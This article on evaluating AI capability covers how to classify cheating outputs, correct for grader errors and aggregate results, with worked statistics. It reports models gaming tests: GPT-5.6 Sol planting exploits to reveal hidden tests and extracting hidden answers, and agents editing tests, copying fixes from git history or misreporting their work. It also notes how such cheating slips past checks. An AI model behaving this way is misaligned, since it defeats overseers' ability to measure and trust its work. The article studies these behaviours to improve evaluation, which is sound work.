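Nearly a third of the DeepAgents score came from runs that did not complete validly. Scoring every crashed run as zero would have discarded real work. The two scaffolds with almost no crashes had by far the worst scores, so finishing without a crash is not evidence that the scaffold allowed a fair test of the model.

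Looking for the cause, Zhang and colleagues found that in 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, the model said in its reasoning that it would take an action but then didn't. These runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones in the same scaffold, so the cause of most of the gap remains unknown. An evaluator with only the Codex CLI results would have correctly classified hundreds of outputs as negative but learned little about Kimi.

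### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Outputs that succeed by a forbidden method are the hardest to classify, because they look like passes. Suppose that in 5 of the 60 positive outputs in the example, the model edited the tests instead of repairing the program. Counting these 5 as successes leaves the rate at 30%. Counting them as failures gives 55 of 200, or 27.5%, and discarding them gives 55 of 195, or 28.2%. The evaluation would classify the capability as absent if it counted them as failures, and as present under either of the other two rules.

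METR faced this choice in June 2026, when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one case, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

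| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

When METR counts cheating as failure, Sol's time horizon measures the length of tasks it completes by permitted means. That is sensible for someone who wants honest work from the model, but it probably underestimates capability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had found no shortcut. Two equally skilled models would get different time horizons if one cheated more, so the figure mixes capability with the propensity to cheat.

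When METR counts cheating as success, it measures the length of the tasks that Sol can get past the grader by any means. Stealing the answer to a 20-hour task may take minutes, so the result is weak evidence of Sol's ability in software engineering. It is better evidence of whether Sol can defeat the controls around it, but an evaluator who wanted to measure that would write tasks for the purpose.

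Discarding the attempts is fair only if cheating has nothing to do with whether an honest attempt would have worked. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, discarding removed attempts that would have failed and made the model look better. Discarding also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the suite had few of them. Of the 228 tasks in the version that METR released in January 2026, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Only five tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than a year of nonstop work, so the remaining data hardly limited the estimate.

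METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and Sol's rank depends on which one is used. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 71 or 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on scores from the company whose model METR was testing. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

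Blocking the route and running the task again is better than applying any of the three rules. Luo and colleagues did this with a task from Agents' Last Exam in which the agent has to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by downloading the description. The researchers blocked network access and gave each model three new attempts. Only Claude Fable 5 passed, and only once. Counting the original downloads as passes would have overrated all three models, and counting them as failures would have underrated Fable 5.

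Repeating a task does not always resolve how to classify its outputs. In another task, the researchers blocked access to a repository's history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. One of seven new attempts found the copy, which the researchers noticed only because they also checked the new runs.

### What makes a route forbidden

To apply any of these rules, an evaluator has to decide which outputs involve cheating, and definitions of cheating differ. The UK's AISI counts any action that is out of scope or against the rules and reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit, according to the news site CyberScoop. According to NIST, CAISI does not require the model to have broken an explicit rule and does not try to work out what the model understood.

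Luo and colleagues are stricter. They call a pass unearned if it does not reflect the intended capability, but they call it a violation only if there is evidence of a mechanism, intent and relevance to the grade. One agent wrote seven requested tests, which all ran successfully, but put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. They classify that pass as unearned but not as a violation. The same output could reasonably count as positive for a claim about the ability to write tests.

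*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt when the agent's commands show its purpose, even if the agent later reversed the action or the environment blocked it. Stated reasoning can support a finding but is not required, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. *Incident-Arena* (2026) scores suspicion from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 marks an attempt, which includes looking for solution files, and 0.85 marks an exploit. An exploit counts as successful only if the run also passed.

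A capability evaluator mainly needs that last distinction. If an agent looks for a solution file, finds nothing and then fixes the timesheet program properly, the run still shows that it can repair programs. *OWE-Bench* may count the same run as an exploit attempt, which is right for a study of how models tend to behave. Intent matters for that study too, but an answer the model copied by accident is no better evidence of skill than one it copied deliberately.

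### Re-examining recorded passes

Researchers have begun to recheck results that benchmarks had recorded as passes. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 of these passes from five benchmarks. For SWE-Bench Pro, they report the share of passed tasks on which a model had at least one confirmed violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Next model compared | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
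| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Many of the violations involved git history, the stored record of changes to a program, which still contained the official fix. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the large falls in the last column to better alignment, because the models did not all have the same access to the history or the internet. The rates also cover only tasks that a model passed, so a task drops out of the calculation if the model stops copying and then fails it. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13.

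Sediqin and colleagues applied four checks to 84 recorded passes by five models on Agents' Last Exam. The original grader had to reproduce the pass, the answer had to be traceable to something the agent computed or legitimately read, the agent must not have made a serious false claim about its work, and five repeat attempts had to give similar scores. Nineteen of the 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions, compared with 76 of 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench.

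These percentages do not measure the share of passes that were correct, because even a genuine repair fails the repetition check if the model cannot repeat it. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed that check. A pass also fails automatically if nobody can rerun the grader. Excluding those cases raises the figure for Agents' Last Exam to 19 of 74, or 26%.

The tracing check bears most directly on whether an output was a false positive. Of the 21 passes by GPT-5.6 Sol that Sediqin and colleagues could assess this way, 10 failed the check, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. In most of the failures across models, the value matched the reference answer but appeared in nothing the agent had run or read. These failures are inferred from missing evidence, but the researchers checked all 49 of Sol's flagged outputs by hand, including those that had not passed, and upheld every flag.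 The check can also miss invented values, because a value looks computed if the agent prints it with a program. When the researchers planted answers in this way, the check caught 2 of 45.

### Writing the rules and reading the transcripts

Before seeing any scores, an evaluator should write down how to treat each kind of doubtful output, with an example that the rule covers and one that it does not. The evaluator should also give the model the rules. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench limited agents to the information provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new prompt allows this and forbids looking up published exploits. This change and similar ones elsewhere also reduced the number of innocent attempts that CAISI's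 reviewers flagged.

Next, two people can separately apply the rules to a small batch of outputs and rewrite any rule that leads to different answers. CAISI does something similar with several reviewer models, starting with overly broad criteria, such as flagging every internet search, and then narrowing them. According to NIST, the reviewer models receive the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. Without the intended solution, they often classified legitimate ways of finding a flag as cheating.

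After the full run, someone has to read transcripts of both positive and negative outputs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes searching for cheating among unusually high scores. METR then read every run in three groups of tasks and found far more attempts to cheat, because many had failed and so had not produced high scores. A failed attempt to cheat is correctly classified as negative, but it is weak evidence that the model could not have done the task honestly. Only reading negatives can raise a score, because that is where an auditor finds good work that the grader rejected. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders, one or two recorded failures per model became passes.

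METR's automatic methods wrongly flagged many runs, so METR used them only to choose which runs people should read. For a small evaluation such as the bug-fixing one, two people could read all 60 positive outputs and a random sample of the 140 negatives that includes every kind of task.

NIST suggests discarding rule-breaking outputs when they are rare, and building a check that marks them as failures when they are common. This is practical, but the two treatments measure different things, as the Sol figures show. It is safer to choose the treatment that fits the claim and keep it regardless of how many outputs break the rules.

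The report should then give the number of outputs in each doubtful category, the tasks they came from, and the result under every reasonable way of classifying them. *OWE-Bench* leaves eleven borderline cases out of its count of exploits but lists them with its published data, so that readers can disagree. The report should also include outputs without a verdict. Sediqin and colleagues could not trace the answers in 28 of Gemini 3.6 Flash's 97 outputs, and found 25 unearned answers among the other 69, which is 36%. They also publish the limits for the rate across all 97, which would be 26% if all 28 untraced answers were earned and 55% if none were.

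## Measuring and correcting the grader's errors

Reading transcripts can show that a grader makes mistakes, but evaluators need to know how often it makes each kind to correct the success rate. In the bug-fixing example, the grader marked 60 of the 200 repairs positive. Suppose experts regrade all 200 and find that only 40 work.

| | Graded positive | Graded negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The repair works** | 36 | 4 | 40 |
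| **The repair does not work** | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| **Total** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly positive outputs that it marks positive, here 36 of 40, or 0.90. Its specificity is the share of truly negative outputs that it marks negative, here 136 of 160, or 0.85. The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity, and the false negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. Although the false positive rate is only 15%, 24 of the 60 positive grades, or 40%, are wrong because most of the repairs are bad.

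### Estimating the two rates from a sample

Experts usually regrade a random sample of the graded positives and another of the graded negatives, since regrading everything would make the grader unnecessary. Suppose they regrade 30 of the 60 positives and find that 18 work, then regrade 35 of the 140 negatives and find that 1 works.

Each sampled positive stands for two outputs and each sampled negative for four. The experts therefore estimate that the grader passed 36 working repairs and failed 4, which gives a sensitivity of 0.90. The same weighting gives a specificity of 0.85. Without the weights, sensitivity would be 18/19 (0.95) and specificity 34/46 (0.74), because positives are a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

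The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the one working repair that the experts found among the 35 negatives. If they had found two, the estimate would have been 0.82, and if they had found none, it would have been 1. Errors also cluster by task because the same tests grade all four attempts, so weak tests may pass four bad repairs. The sample should therefore cover many tasks.

Experts should grade without seeing the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether titles recommended by other models were in a catalogue. People labelled the titles on a form that showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their labels towards the verdict. A grader tested this way may look more accurate than it is.

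### Why agreement is a poor summary

The grader and the experts agree on 172 of the 200 repairs, or 86%. A grader that marked every repair as failed would agree with the experts on 160, or 80%. If only 4 of the 200 repairs had worked, that same grader would reach 98% agreement without identifying any of the working repairs.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

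Chance agreement is how often the grader and the experts would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their usual share of positives. The grader marks 30% positive and the experts 20%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.62, and κ = (0.86 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.63. The grader that marks everything negative has a κ of zero.

Kappa still depends on how common successes are. With the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa would fall to about 0.16 if only 2% of the repairs worked. Kappa also doesn't show whether the grader is too lenient or too strict, which an evaluator needs to know to correct the success rate.

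Caban (2026) says in *Measurement Without Validity* that Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters to grade every output. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa when judges rotate but each output gets the same number of grades, and Krippendorff's alpha when that number varies. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban reviewed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

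Many researchers call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial" agreement, but Caban says this label has no special authority in AI evaluation. The grader in the example would have a kappa above 0.61 and still report a success rate of 30% for a model whose true rate is 20%. In simulations from Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), even a judge with a kappa of 0.81 caused significance tests to show differences between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

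### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work back from the observed rate to the true one. Let p be the rate the grader reports and θ the true rate. The grader's positives consist of the good outputs it accepts and the bad outputs it fails to reject:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

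and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for model judges. In the example, the true rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%. This is below the 28% cut-off, although the observed rate of 30% was above it. To reach the cut-off after correction, the model would have needed 72 positive grades instead of 60.

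The comparison is fair only if 28% is also a true rate, as it would be if experts graded the junior programmers' repairs by hand. If the same program graded those repairs with the same error rates, the programmers' corrected rate would be 17%, and the model would still be ahead. But people may make different mistakes from a model. A programmer who understands the timesheet complaint, for example, is unlikely to write a repair that works for only one shift.

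The direction of the correction depends on the true rate. With these error rates, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of 60%. The observed rate is too high for models below that level and too low for models above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a specificity of 0.70, where the errors cancel out at a true rate of 75%. Grader errors also shrink the measured differences between models. Two models with true rates of 20% and 40% would get observed rates of 30% and 45%, so the measured gap would be three quarters of the real one.

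### How the correction adds uncertainty

The correction subtracts a constant from the observed rate and divides the result by 0.75. This also divides the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) by 0.75. If the 200 outputs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, for the observed rate of 30%, and 4.3 points for the corrected rate.

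This still treats the sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. Suppose they came from a separate calibration set of outputs that experts had graded, with m₁ truly positive and m₀ truly negative. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

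where n is the number of outputs in the evaluation. With 40 positives and 60 negatives in the calibration set, the standard error rises to 6.7 points. The 28% cut-off is then only 1.2 standard errors above the corrected rate, so the evidence that the model falls short is weak.

Over half the variance now comes from the specificity estimate, because 80% of the model's outputs are truly negative. Splitting the same number of expert grades into 20 positives and 80 negatives in the calibration set would give a standard error of 6.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each class and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

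Running the automatic grader on more outputs reduces only the first term of the formula. In one of the paper's examples, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and the observed rate is 30%. An evaluator would then need about 200 expert grades to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even if the automatic grader scored an unlimited number of outputs.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. Dividing by a J of 0.2, for example, multiplies any error in the numerator by five.

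Poor estimates of a grader's error rates can also produce impossible results. In the catalogue study, the specificity for one film dataset was estimated from only three labels, and three of the dataset's four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no formula can recover a rate from a grader that never flags anything.

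*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with better evidence. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.87 from 70 labelled cases and a specificity of 0.97 from 94, then resampled both rates 10,000 times so that the final interval reflected their uncertainty. When the observed rate was below 3.2%, the corrected rate would have been negative, so the researchers set it to zero. This limit is a serious problem for an evaluator looking for a rare dangerous success, because a true rate of 1% could be indistinguishable from false positives.

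### Error rates of model judges and verifiers

Some model judges are far less accurate than the grader in the example. The judge in *Catching One in Five* checked conversations by agents that carry out transactions and found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect it should have. If a defective output should count as negative, each missed defect can become a false positive.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared model-based graders, called verifiers, that use screenshots and other records to decide whether an agent completed a web task. Their Universal Verifier scores how relevant every screenshot is to each rubric item, then examines the most relevant screenshots for each item. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106.

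| Verifier | Model used | False positives, in-house set | False negatives, in-house set | False positives, outside set | False negatives, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

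Replacing the older models with GPT-5.2 made both existing verifiers stricter, which lowered their false positive rates but raised their false negative rates. The Universal Verifier has by far the lowest false positive rates. The outside set is the better guide to the Universal Verifier's accuracy, because the researchers used the in-house set while developing it.

On the outside set, the verifier still failed 31% of the runs that people judged successful. With those error rates, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 38.5%, and an institute might miss a dangerous capability. The original WebVoyager verifier errs in the opposite direction and would give a score of 66% to an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

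Rosset and colleagues say their verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Its kappa with the outside annotators was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. Matching human agreement is a limited standard, since it depends partly on how often the annotators disagreed. When the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The reasoning may have revealed failures they had missed, or they may have deferred to the verifier.

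### Reusing error rates for another model

An evaluator can save expert time by measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every later model. This is valid only if the grader makes each kind of error equally often on every model's outputs, a condition that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance.

Results from Rosset and colleagues suggest that the assumption can fail badly. They checked the verifier from Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, against the Universal Verifier. The Online-Mind2Web verifier had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 17% for Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. For GPT-5, the rates were 49% and 24%.

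The benchmark's verifier gave GPT-5 a success rate of 62%. Correcting this with the error rates from Fara-7B would give (0.62 + 0.77 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.77 − 1), or 65%. The Universal Verifier put the rate at 49%, so the correction would have moved the score in the wrong direction. This may be because failed runs by a stronger agent look more like successes, though the Universal Verifier's own errors may explain part of the difference.

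The catalogue study is more encouraging. Its judge came from the same company as one of the four models, but it understated all four models' rates by about the same amount, roughly 4 points. Evaluators can check whether a judge's error differs between models by having experts regrade a few dozen outputs from each new model.

In the bug-fixing example, the result would reverse if the grader's specificity for the new model were 0.95 instead of 0.85, because the corrected rate would be 29%, just above the cut-off. With a specificity of 0.80, the corrected rate would be 14%.

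### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Experts grade a random sample of the current outputs, and the evaluator uses the automatic grades to adjust for the sample being unrepresentative. In a refined version called PPI++, the estimate is

expert rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate in the sample)

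where λ is a weight based on how useful the automatic grades are.

Suppose experts regrade a random 50 of the 200 repairs and accept 11 (22%). The grader had marked 17 of those 50 positive (34%), but only 30% of all 200. The sample probably contains slightly too many good repairs, so the estimate should be lower than 22%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 22 + (30 − 34) = 18%. With λ = 0.56, which minimises the variance for these 50 outputs, it is just under 20%. With λ = 0, the evaluator ignores the grader and reports 22%.

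Arawjo gives a formula for how much the automatic grades help:

effective number of expert grades = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

where m is the number of outputs that experts graded, N is the total and ρ is the correlation between the expert and automatic grades. In the example, ρ² is about 0.43, so 50 expert grades are worth about 74. With thousands of automatically graded outputs, the same 50 would be worth at most 88. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile from a ρ² of about 0.4 and finds little benefit below 0.2. An evaluator with 200 short programs might prefer to have experts grade them all.

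The method assumes a random sample, and Arawjo advises at least 30 expert grades, with 15 as an absolute minimum. The evaluator must not use the expert-graded outputs to improve the grader's prompt, since the grader would then perform better on them than on the rest. Perfect agreement on a small sample is a problem because the method would then treat the grader as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false positive and one invented false negative to such a sample and disclosing them.

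Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate if the calibration set has a different mix of outputs from the set being evaluated. Suppose the calibration set came from an earlier model whose repairs worked half the time. The grader would mark 52.5% of them positive, an overstatement of only 2.5 points. With λ = 1, the estimate for the new model would be 27.5% instead of 20%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 20% if the grader's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

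If experts can regrade a random sample of the new model's outputs, prediction-powered inference is safer because it measures the grader's errors on that model. If the evaluator has only an older calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen correction handles a change in the success rate better, though it still relies on judge invariance.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Researchers can also audit the tasks and their tests instead of regrading outputs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

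OpenAI reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other issues. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

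The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI selected because its model struggled with them. Unfair tests are one reason a model struggles, so the rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of all 500, and any flaws in the other 362 would raise that share. Even 16% is above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

The 59.4% figure is not a false negative rate, because a flawed test also rejects wrong solutions and accepts correct ones that happen to use the expected details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task did not. The same tests may therefore reject correct solutions more often when a model has not seen the official fix.

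Auditing only hard problems can also miss tests that are too lenient. In the bug-fixing example, an evaluator who rechecked only the 140 failures would find the 4 good repairs among them and raise the score from 30% to 32%. The true rate is 20%, so correcting only the false negatives would make the score less accurate.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) mostly examined changes that had passed the tests. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that the share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. In a separate check of failed changes, the tests had rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 problems. That check was small and did not target problems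 that models found hard.

Maintainers rejected some of the passing code for poor quality, which matters to a company that wants finished code but doesn't make the pass a false positive when the claim is only that a model can fix the fault. METR adds that the agents had no chance to revise their work, so it doesn't claim that they can't satisfy a maintainer.

The maintainers were also an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68% of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they sometimes do, the adjusted rates are too high.

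### SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter examined all of them and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the full set), while human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

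These percentages describe the whole benchmark better than the February figure does, but they are calculated as if all 445 unflagged tasks were sound. OpenAI doesn't report reviewing a random sample of those tasks, so nobody can tell how many broken ones the filter missed. Lenient tests may be especially easy to miss, because a bad solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate. Even among the flagged tasks, the two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

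*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, written the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks and names lenient tests as a common problem. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. Random selection makes the audit better suited to finding lenient tests, but the audit relies heavily on one model's judgement.

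OpenAI also reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Excluding tasks whose main problem was lenient tests, its reviewers found that about a quarter of the benchmark had flaws that could make a good solution fail. If those flaws always caused failure, the highest possible score would be about 75%. Models must therefore be passing some of the flawed tasks, either by guessing what the tests require or by copying the official fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying. Correcting a score by adding all the flawed tasks as successes would count the ones the model already passed twice and leave the copied passes in the score.

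## Turning graded outputs into one result

After regrading the bug-fixing model's outputs, the experts found that 40 of its 200 repairs work, an average success rate of 20%. An evaluator could also count the programs the model repaired at least once, or those it repaired every time. These measures support different claims, and the choice of measure can change whether the evaluator concludes that the capability is present.

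### One average, two different models

Suppose that in case A, the 40 working repairs came from 10 programs that the model repaired in all four attempts. In case B, the model repaired 40 programs once each and failed in the other three attempts at each.

| Aggregate | Claim it supports | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | How often one attempt at a random task works | 20% | 20% |
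| Solved at least once in four attempts | How many tasks a user could solve by retrying and picking out a working answer | 20% | 80% |
| Solved in at least three of four attempts | How many tasks the model usually solves | 20% | 0% |
| Solved in all four attempts | How many tasks the model may solve dependably | 20% | 0% |

The capability is absent in both cases when judged by the mean, because the mean is 20% and the cut-off is 28%. Suppose instead that the users are programmers who can test four candidate repairs for each program and keep one that works, and that the cut-off is a working repair for half of the programs. The capability is then absent in case A and present in case B. A company that wants to leave some faults entirely to the model might instead require it to repair 15% of the programs every time. By that standard, the capability is present in case A and absent in case B.

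Each aggregate needs its own cut-off. The 28% comes from junior programmers who tried each program once, so comparing it with the 80% in case B would give the model four tries and the programmers one. Four successes out of four are only moderate evidence of dependability, since a model that succeeds on 80% of its tries would succeed all four times on 41% of tasks.

Cases A and B are extremes, because 40 successes with at most four per program must come from between 10 and 40 programs. Real results are often closer to case A. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

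Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models and 228 METR tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and their chance of success had depended only on the model and the length of the task. Retrying therefore helps less than one would expect from the average success rate.

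### Pass@k and its estimator

Researchers call success in at least one of k attempts pass@k. To estimate it for a task, they run the model n times, where n is at least k, and count the c successes. Chen and colleagues gave the standard formula in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. In case B, a program that the model repaired once in four attempts has six possible pairs of attempts. Three of those pairs contain the success, so the program's pass@2 is 50%. The average pass@2 over all 50 programs, including the 10 that the model never repaired, is 40%. In case A, the average is 20%.

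Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate that is too low on average. For the same program, this shortcut gives 44% instead of 50%. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The error shrinks with more attempts. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) with 50 successes in 200 attempts, both methods give a pass@10 of 94% to 95%.

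A worse mistake is to average over tasks before applying the formula. With a mean of 20%, this gives 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, for four attempts, but the true figure in case A is 20%. Evaluators should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. It criticises evaluators who run the model once and use the number of test cases as n. If a single repair passes 9 of its 12 tests, putting n = 12 and c = 9 into the formula gives a pass@2 of 95%, although the model has made one attempt and failed.

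Four attempts per program are too few to show what a persistent user could achieve. If the model had a 5% chance of repairing a particular program on each attempt, it would fail all four attempts 81% of the time, but 100 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The model may therefore be able to repair some of the 40 unrepaired programs in case A if a user runs it 100 times on each. The evaluator has to run many more attempts to rule that out.

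Grading errors can distort the share of programs solved at least once much more than the mean. The automatic grader in the example passes 15% of bad repairs and fails 10% of good ones, which raises the mean from 20% to 30%. If its errors were independent, it would pass at least one bad repair on about 19 of the 40 programs the model never repaired in case A. The share solved at least once would then appear to be 58% and the share solved every time 13%, although both are actually 20%. If the grader instead made the same error on all four repairs of a program, both shares would appear to be about 30%. The Rogan-Gladen correction corrects only the mean, so an evaluator who needs pass@k should have experts check the positives on every task the model appears to have solved.

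### Partial credit and weights

An evaluator can also divide each task into steps and average the share of steps completed. Suppose each repair has three steps: reproducing the fault, finding it and fixing it. The model completes all three in its 40 successes, the first two in 80 of its failures and none in the other 80. It therefore completes 280 of 600 steps, for a mean subtask score of 47%.

This score is useful if a programmer will finish the job, but comparing it with the 28% cut-off would produce a false alarm. The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the task. Adding a fourth step that every attempt completes, such as opening the file, would raise it to 60%.

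Weights matter when tasks come in families of near variants. Suppose 20 of the 50 programs are versions of the timesheet program, the other 30 are unrelated, and the 10 that the model repairs in case A are all timesheet programs. If every program has equal weight, the model scores 20%. If every family has equal weight, it scores 1.6%, because it repairs half of one family and none of the other 30.

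The first figure describes a program drawn at random from the set, and the second describes a typical program from a family drawn at random. The second is closer to what the evaluator wants to know when making a claim about unfamiliar programs in general. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR compromises when it fits its curves by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. This weighting would give the bug-fixing model 6.5%. It keeps large families from dominating without almost ignoring their tasks, but the result no longer describes any particular way of drawing a task.

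### Correcting for guesses

On multiple-choice questions, some correct answers are guesses. Suppose a model gets 55% of four-option questions right. If K is the share of questions it knows, and it picks an option at random on the rest, then

0.55 = K + 0.25 × (1 − K)

so K = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40%. If the claim is that the model knows at least half of the material, the raw score suggests that it does and the corrected score suggests that it doesn't. The correction makes no difference to a comparison with people who took the same test, provided the evaluator applies it to both, because it never changes the order of two scores.

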